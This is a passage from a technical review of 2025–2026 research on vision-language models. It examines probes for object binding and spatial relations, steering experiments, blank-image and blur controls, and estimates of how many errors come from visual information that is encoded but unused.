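Some facts concern pairs of patches, and a linear probe can miss these even without pooling. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, tested whether encoders represent that two patches belong to the same object. Their linear probe computes

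score = **w**·**x** + **w**·**y** + b

where **x** and **y** are the features of the two patches. Suppose **w**·**x** is 3 for any patch of a mug and 1 for any patch of a plate. If b is 0, two mug patches score 6, two plate patches score 2, and one of each scores 4. The mixed pair always falls exactly halfway between the other two, so no cutoff can separate "same" from "different".

A quadratic probe multiplies features of one patch by features of the other:

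score = (W₁**x**)·(W₂**y**) + b

Suppose one feature is 1 for patches of the mug and −1 for patches of the plate. Multiplying its values at two patches gives 1 if they belong to the same object and −1 if they belong to different objects, so a cutoff at 0 separates the two cases. Attention also multiplies features from two positions, so a transformer can in principle make this comparison.

The team used photographs of complex scenes, in which 72.6% of the patch pairs come from different objects. The best quadratic probe on each encoder scored:

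| Encoder | Accuracy (%) | Errors removed, compared with always answering "different" (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | 90.2 | 64 |
| ImageNet classifier | 84.2 | 42 |
| CLIP | 82.9 | 38 |
| MAE | 76.3 | 14 |

On DINOv2-Large, the quadratic probe did significantly better than linear probes. It also beat a probe that first classified each patch by object type and then compared the types. The encoder must therefore represent more than object type, such as which of two identical cars a patch belongs to.

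These results do show differences between encoders. MAE, which learns by filling in hidden parts of pictures, contains little of this information in a form that the probe can read. Even in DINOv2 and CLIP, the signal has limits. *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (2026) reports that it weakens as the patches get farther apart, roughly as

p(d) = p∞ + A e^(−d/ℓ)

where p(d) is the probability that the probe links two patches of the same object at distance d, and ℓ sets how quickly this falls. It levels off at p∞ instead of reaching zero, because a weaker part of the signal depends on the type of object and not on distance. The probes therefore often fail to link distant parts of large objects, and they confuse separate objects of the same type more often than objects of different types.

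This could be an encoder limitation for tasks such as following a long path through BlindTest's subway maps. But the study used photographs, and a language model could still follow a path by linking one short stretch to the next.

*Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a way to tell whether information is missing from the patch features or hidden by pooling. It compares three probes: one on pooled features, one given the location of the relevant patches, and one that has to learn the location. If the pooled probe fails and the probe given the location succeeds, the patches contain the information. If the probe that learns the location also succeeds, a simple readout can find the relevant patches without being given their location.

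### What a language model can repair

Weak encoder features do not always lead to wrong answers. Takishita and colleagues weakened CLIP's features and measured how well the language model made up for it. They used LLaVA-1.5 with 7 and 13 billion parameters and two other VLMs that use the same encoder. Their test has 2,840 marked parts of animals and people in 567 photographs. An isolated patch of fur could belong to almost any part, so identifying the part usually requires information from the rest of the picture.

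The researchers applied the logit lens to the image vectors and checked how high the right word, such as "ear", ranked in the vocabulary. Their score is

1 − log(rank) / log(size of vocabulary)

and they used the best patch of each part. A score of 0.8 is less precise than it sounds. In a vocabulary of 32,000 entries, it means that the right word ranks about eighth.

They then blocked attention between the marked part and the rest of the picture. Blocking it only in the language model barely lowered the score, so the encoder normally supplies most of the necessary context. Blocking it in both components caused a large drop. Blocking it only in the encoder left the score close to normal, especially in the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA, so the language model had evidently combined the part with its surroundings itself.

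The repair was nearly complete in this model when the team blocked only the last 6 of the encoder's 24 layers. Blocking the last 12 lowered the score further, and blocking the last 18 was almost as harmful as blocking all 24. Since keeping only the first six layers intact brought almost no benefit, the visual details that the language model can't replace seem to depend mostly on layers 7 to 18. Takishita and colleagues conclude instead that the first six layers extract these details.

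In the experiment, the marked part still had its own features and the other patches still represented the rest of the picture, so the language model had all the information it needed, though in separate places. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a language model can restore information the encoder has lost. If the encoder produces the same features at every patch for a narrow gap as for no gap, the language model can't tell the two apart.

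### Which judgments each diagnosis covers

The evidence that the language model is at fault is strongest for things that a readout can find in individual patches or add up across them, such as stones on a board, colours in a grid, points on a chart and cubes of each colour. Training the VLM with its encoder frozen also greatly improved its answers about the cubes and about Huang and colleagues' charts.

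The evidence against the encoder is strongest for relations that involve the arrangement of many parts. The clearest case is the direction in which a cloud of points has rotated. Gazak and colleagues' encoder probes did badly on this task, and so did a VLM fine-tuned on it. The probes could have missed something, but the fine-tuned VLM's poor performance is further evidence against the encoder. For connected colours, the only evidence is the failed pooled probe, and for the tightly packed shapes that Le and colleagues tested, the only evidence is the models' wrong answers.

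Whether the encoder is at fault also depends on which encoder a VLM uses and whether it was trained further. Tong and colleagues' results concern the original CLIP and similar encoders, which most open VLMs of 2023 used without further training. Developers of many newer VLMs train the encoder together with the language model, and in *Grid2Matrix* this removed the encoder's trouble with dense grids.

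## Testing whether decodable information is used

When a probe succeeds and the model fails, the model may not be using the information the probe decodes, or that information may be irrelevant. To distinguish these cases, researchers have to change the visual information and check whether the model's answer changes accordingly. Tartaglini and colleagues swapped features between two charts. Three other studies from 2026 remove the picture, blur part of it, or estimate how many of a model's errors occur even though the right answer is decodable.

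### Steering a model's answer

Steering means changing a model's internal vectors while it runs to push its answer in a chosen direction. In *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) used steering on questions from the ViewSpatial-Bench test about where one object is relative to another from the camera's perspective. The right answer is left or right for 518 questions, above or below for 376, and front or back for 153. The model chooses between two options, so guessing scores 50%.

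For the above/below questions, the team averaged the vectors **h** at the answer position separately for each right answer, and took the difference:

**d** = mean(**h** | above) − mean(**h** | below)

For a new question, they added a multiple of this direction, **h**′ = **h** + α**d**. If the answer depends on **d**, a positive α should make "above" more likely and a negative α should make it less likely. This happened in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and steering left and right worked the same way. On front/back questions, the answers moved in the opposite direction.

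Adding the same vector every time pushes all answers the same way, so the team also tried amplifying the signal already present in the model. At each of several layers, they measured how far the activations leaned towards "above" or "below" and pushed them further in that direction. This raised accuracy on above/below questions from 58.5% to 79% without retraining and hardly changed left/right accuracy. Doing the same in early layers had no effect.

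Liao and colleagues set out to show that the usual explanation, in which the model has the information but doesn't use it and needs only a small intervention to do so, is wrong. They built a case that seemed to fit this explanation. A linear probe at the answer position told above from below with 94.1% accuracy, compared with 63% for shuffled labels.

### Replacing the picture with a grey blank

As a control, Liao and colleagues asked the same questions with a grey rectangle in place of the picture, to check whether a gain from steering depends on the picture. Fu and colleagues had earlier used blank images to measure how well VLMs guess.

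The accuracies below are percentages for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The model's scores are balanced, averaging its accuracy for each of the two possible correct answers, so always answering "above" would score 50%. The last column uses a real picture from a different question of the same kind, because a blank image might be unusual enough to disrupt the model.

| Question | Probe | Right picture | Grey blank | Wrong picture |
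|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 84.9 | 82.6 | 50.7 | 50.7 |
| Above or below | 94.1 | 69.8 | 70.3 | 68.6 |
| Front or back | 77.2 | 31.6 | 46.3 | 45.7 |

The model uses the picture to tell left from right. When a lamp is to the left of a sofa, it answers "left" about four times in five. Without the picture, it does no better than chance.

Before steering, the model answered 58.5% of the 376 questions about above and below correctly. It got about 99% of the roughly 117 "above" cases right but only about 40% of the roughly 259 "below" cases, because it said "above" far too often. Amplification raised its score by 21 points with the picture and by 19 points with a grey blank instead, so it mostly improved the model's guessing.

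The strangest results are for front and back, where the model does worse than chance. When a chair is in front of a table, it answers that the chair is behind the table about two times in three. A model that didn't use the picture would score about 50%, and this one scores nearly that when given the blank picture. So it must be getting depth from the picture and giving the opposite answer. Reversing all its answers would raise its score to about 68%.

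Other interventions pass this test. In *Knowing Isn't Always Saying* (2026), replacing internal vectors that encode positions had an effect of 0.156 in a Qwen model and 0.168 in a LLaVA model. With a blank image, the effect was about ±0.04, which is within the noise.

### What the above/below probe could be reading

Liao and colleagues conclude that the probe that scored 94.1% detects a default towards "above", not visual information. But a fixed default can't explain the model's scores, because it would give a balanced accuracy of 50%. The model scores 70.3% when a blank grey image replaces the picture, and amplification raises this by another 12 points, to about 82%.

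Many of the answers must be predictable from the wording of the questions, most likely from the names of the objects, since a ceiling lamp is rarely below a table. The answer position receives information from both the question and the picture, so a probe there can learn such regularities too.

This may explain the whole 94.1%, or the probe may also pick up information from the picture. If it does, the answer position contains visual information that the model doesn't use, a conclusion Liao and colleagues reject. They applied their control to the model's answers and to the gain from steering. Running the probe on vectors from grey images would show which explanation is right.

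They also point out that probes on the averaged image vectors do little better than they do with shuffled labels. But the same is true for left and right, where the model clearly uses the picture. Like Chandhok and colleagues' probes for arrangement, these probes receive only an average of the patches and no question, so we can conclude little from their failure.

A picture can influence a model's answers even when the model is equally accurate without it. In one of Fu and colleagues' tests, the picture changed many of a model's answers without improving its score. Comparing individual answers with and without the picture would be a stricter control than comparing accuracies.

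### The same test on fourteen models

Liao and colleagues repeated the test on 13 other open-weight VLMs. The balanced accuracies with the right picture, in per cent:

| Model | Left/right | Above/below | Front/back |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 65.8 | 57.5 | 38.1 |
| InternVL3-8B | 86.0 | 89.5 | 30.9 |
| InternVL3-14B | 88.0 | 90.0 | 28.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.5 | – | 52.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 67.3 | 75.9 | 43.0 |
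| Gemma-3-27B | 69.8 | 78.4 | 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 70.7 | 65.9 | 47.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 82.6 | 69.8 | 31.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 87.7 | 94.6 | 22.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 75.3 | 66.6 | 37.8 |
| Pixtral-12B | 70.8 | 74.5 | 42.2 |
| SpaceOm | 75.6 | 65.3 | 47.3 |
| SpaceQwen-3B | 50.2 | 56.2 | 49.9 |
| SmolVLM-2.2B | 47.4 | 57.4 | 47.8 |

The study's abstract says that all fourteen models show the same three outcomes, but the table doesn't support this. Three models score at chance on left/right questions. With 153 front/back questions, a score has to be about 42% or lower to be clearly below the 50% expected by chance, and only six models score that low.

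Qwen3-VL-8B scores 94.6% on the above/below questions, but Liao and colleagues report that the models do about as well on them without the right picture. If so, the objects' names nearly determine the answer, and these questions are a poor test of vision for any model.

### Wrong sign or different convention

The models give the reversed answers only on the ViewSpatial questions and don't have a general problem with depth. Qwen2.5-VL-7B is right 99.5% of the time when judging which tabletop object is in front of another, and 72.8% of the time when judging which object is closer to the camera.

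The reversal may come from the labels. From a camera's perspective, "in front" can mean nearer to the camera or further ahead in the direction it points. If ViewSpatial uses one convention and a model uses the other, a model with perfect depth perception would score zero. Better models would then score worse, and in the InternVL3 family the larger models do fall further below chance. Qwen3-VL-8B, the newest model tested, scores lowest.

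Liao and colleagues asked whether the object was "closer" or "farther" instead, and accuracy rose only from 28.1% to 32.7%. If the answer key for the new questions is correct, this would rule out a misunderstanding of "front" as the cause of the low accuracy. But if ViewSpatial labels the farther object "front" and the team translated "front" as "closer", the new labels would be reversed too. Comparing the labels with the measured distances in the scenes would show whether this happened.

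The team also suspects a conflict between conventions, though they describe it as learned by the models and leave its origin to future work. In Qwen3-VL-8B, they undid the reversal without training by rotating the vectors by about 180 degrees, which raised accuracy from 21.4% to 77.1%. Reversing every answer would give 78.6%, so the rotation seems to do little more than that. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the best rotation raised accuracy by 15.5 points, and a trained edit raised it by 42.9.

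The models' answers to depth questions change when the image is removed, so the models do use depth information from the image. A gap between the probe's results and the models' answers would have suggested that they don't.

### Blurring the region the question is about

A blank removes the whole picture. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* tests whether a model depends on the relevant part of it. If the question is whether there is a spoon in the picture, an object detector looks for the spoon and the software blurs that region. The study then compares the model's probabilities for the next word with the original picture, p, and with the blurred one, p′:

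VSI = Σₐ p(a) log [p(a) / p′(a)]

The Visual Sensitivity Index (VSI) is zero if the blur changes nothing, and a question counts as insensitive in the study if its VSI is below 0.05. For example, if the probability of "yes" falls from 0.90 to 0.80 and "no" has the remaining probability, VSI is about 0.04, so the question is insensitive. If "yes" falls to 0.70 instead, VSI is about 0.12.

Between 40% and 97% of the questions were insensitive, depending on the model and the test. Blurring the whole picture cut Qwen3-VL-8B's share of insensitive questions from 41.5% to 6.0%, so that model depends on the picture as a whole.

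The study then tested whether the encoders register the blur. It used 83 images on which Qwen3-VL-8B was insensitive, and trained a linear probe on each model's own encoder to tell the blurred version from the original. In per cent:

| Model | Probe detects blur | Top answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.4 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 76.4 | 6.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 74.1 | 8.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 72.2 | 6.0 |
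| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 78.9 | 10.8 |
| Idefics3-8B | 75.3 | 8.4 |

With 83 images, the rates in the last column correspond to between two and nine changed answers. The study subtracts these rates from the probes' accuracy and reports a gap of 66 to 71 points between encoder and output. But a probe that guessed would score 50%, so the gap would be 50 points if the model never changed its answer. The probes are only 22 to 29 points better than guessing. Qwen3-VL-8B's rate of changed answers is also low partly because the study chose images on which that model was insensitive.

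### Does detecting blur mean the answer was encoded?

A probe can detect blur from the loss of sharp edges without needing a feature that represents an object such as a spoon. Its success shows that blur changed the encoder's output, but doesn't show that the output contained the answer to the question.

An answer that stays the same when an object is blurred can still be correct. A blurred bus still looks like a bus, and the plate and fork next to a blurred spoon make it reasonable to guess that a spoon is there. On POPE, which tests whether models can tell if an object is in the picture, Qwen3-VL-8B's error rate was only 10.5% on the fifth of questions where it was least sensitive, and zero on the most sensitive fifth. On MMVP, which is built from CLIP-blind pairs, its error rate was lower on the least sensitive fifth (15%) than on the most sensitive (25%).

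Another problem with POPE is that about half of its questions ask about objects that are not in the image, so there is no relevant region to blur. The detector still found a region for more than 97% of all questions, so for most questions about absent objects, the blur must have covered something else. The correct answer to those questions was "no" both before and after blurring.

The six models tend to be insensitive on the same questions, with an average rank correlation of 0.40. The study takes this as a sign that encoder training determines which pictures models ignore. It could also mean that some objects remain recognisable after blurring or can be inferred from their surroundings.

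The best candidates for unused information are 11 questions that three of the models answered wrongly with high confidence, and on which the blur had almost no effect. In some of them, the models answered that a clearly visible object was absent. But blurring an object would also have no effect if the encoder had never represented it. A probe trained on the question itself, such as whether there is a spoon, could show whether the encoder's output contained the information.

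### Dividing errors into two kinds

In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) train probes on the answer. They distinguish failures of representation, in which the model's image vectors lack the evidence for the right answer, from failures of use, in which the vectors contain the evidence but the model still answers wrongly. They estimate what share of errors are failures of use.

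The team tested LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 6,074 photographs with annotated objects. Each question asks for the colour, material or shape of an object, for example "What is the color of the traffic light?". The model chooses from 11 colours, 15 materials or 5 shapes.

The attribute probe builds on the logit lens. For every image vector inside the marked object, at every layer of the language model, the team ranked the vocabulary by how well each word fits that vector. The score is the share of competing words that rank below the right one. If "red" ranks above eight of the ten other colours, it scores 0.8. The actual scoring also counts spellings with capital letters and spaces. The team averaged the scores over the object at each layer and trained a logistic regression to combine these averages into a yes-or-no result. A second probe tests whether the model has located the object.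 An error counts as a failure to use the information if both probes give a positive result.

Given one random case in which the object has the named attribute and one in which it doesn't, the best pair of probes scores the first higher 95% of the time in LLaVA and 91% of the time in Qwen. The attribute probe avoids a weakness of the above/below probe, because the question's wording can't influence the image vectors.

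The probes found the evidence in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's.

### Bounds for an imperfect probe

These shares would be exact only if the probes never made mistakes. To allow for mistakes, Veikherman and colleagues derive bounds from two altered versions of each picture. One adds visual noise over the object to make the evidence harder to find, and the other blurs the surroundings to make the object stand out.

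Consider only the model's errors, and let u be the unknown share that are failures of use. The probe fails to find evidence in a share m of them. Some of these misses occur where the evidence is present and some where it is absent:

m = P(miss | present)·u + P(miss | absent)·(1 − u)

The first term can't be negative, so m ≥ P(miss | absent)·(1 − u). Nobody knows P(miss | absent), because nobody knows which errors lack the evidence. The team assumes that it is at least as high as the miss rate on the noisy pictures, m₋. Then m ≥ m₋(1 − u), which gives

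u ≥ 1 − m / m₋

The upper bound works the same way. If the probe detects evidence in a share d of the errors, and in a share d₊ of the versions with blurred surroundings, then

u ≤ d / d₊

In LLaVA, m is 15.6% and the lower bound is 77.5%, which implies that the probe missed the evidence in about 69% of the noisy pictures (1 − 0.156/0.69 ≈ 0.775). Qwen's lower bound is 61.0%, which implies a miss rate of about 77%. The upper bound is not very informative, because blurring the surroundings barely helps the probe. For LLaVA, d₊ is 88.8%, so the upper bound is about 95%.

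The lower bounds depend on the assumption about m₋. If LLaVA's probe missed only half of the cases that truly lack evidence, its lower bound would fall to 69%. If Qwen's probe missed 60% of them, its lower bound would fall to 50%.

The assumption could fail for objects with typical colours. The image vectors of a banana may rank "yellow" highly because the encoder recognises a banana, even if it lost the colour. The probe would then detect colour evidence that isn't there. Noise hides the banana as well as its colour, so the miss rate would be higher on noisy pictures than in these cases, and the lower bound would be too high.

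The noise test shows that the probe depends on the object's pixels. As noise increases from 0% to 90%, detection in LLaVA falls from 86.5% to 10.4%. The above/below probe needs a similar check.

### Errors that may not be failures of use

The probe may detect evidence for the right answer even when the evidence for a wrong one is stronger. Suppose the right answer is "red", which ranks above nine of the ten other colours in the image vectors but below "orange". The score is 0.9, so the probe would probably count the evidence as present. If the model answers "orange", this counts as a failure to use the evidence, even though the model gave the answer its image vectors support best.

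The labels are another source of doubt. The team merged the dataset's descriptions into broader groups to get short lists of options. "Off white" and "silver" count as grey, and "octagonal" counts as triangular. A model that calls an octagonal sign round is therefore marked wrong, and a probe trained on the same labels may find evidence for "triangular". LLaVA got 39.2% of the questions wrong, and some of these errors must come from the labels.

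The team also tried to correct the errors by increasing the language model's attention to the marked object, multiplying its weight by about 7.4 before the weights were rescaled to add up to one. This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probes had found evidence and 12% of the others. It also made 4.7% of the correct answers wrong. The difference between 25.2% and 12% supports the division into two kinds of error. But about three quarters of the errors attributed to unused evidence remained, so too little attention to the object doesn't explain most of them.

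Another approach assigns errors to stages without reading the model's vectors. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) tested models on questions such as which country a pictured actor comes from. They discarded every question that any of their models could answer with a white canvas in place of the picture. When a model recognised the actor but answered wrongly, they repeated the question with the actor's name in it. If the answer was then right, they classed the error as a failure to use the picture to retrieve a fact the model had stored. They warn that their categories describe how a model behaves in the tests and don't establish what caused an error.

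### From colours to line crossings

The estimates of 84.4% and 70.0% apply to the colour, material and shape of a single object. Veikherman and colleagues say their probe would need further extensions to handle counting and relations between objects, which make up most of BlindTest.

Colour is an especially easy case because a single patch of a red car is enough to show that the car is red. In *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026), linear probes on the connector's output detected six colours with at least 99.6% accuracy in three VLMs. Shape is closer to what BlindTest requires, since it depends on the object's whole outline, and the attribute probe does worst on it. In LLaVA, the probe ranks a true case above a false one 91% of the time for shape, compared with 97% for colour.

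The probe also works only if the right word can be read from the image vectors. "Red" can be read from a patch of a red car, but when two lines cross twice, "two" should not be readable from any single patch, because the crossings are in different parts of the picture.

The definitions still apply to line crossings if a different probe replaces this one. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues' probes were nearly perfect on crossings, so nearly all the crossing errors of their two small models would count as failures of use, unless the probes relied on a shortcut. Far fewer errors would count as failures of use when models judge which way a cloud of points has rotated, because Gazak and colleagues' encoder probes did badly on that task.

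The share of errors due to unused information therefore probably varies too much between judgments to be estimated for lines and circles from the colour figures. To estimate it for line crossings, researchers would need to run a crossing probe on the images that a model gets wrong, then run it again with noise over the places where the lines meet.
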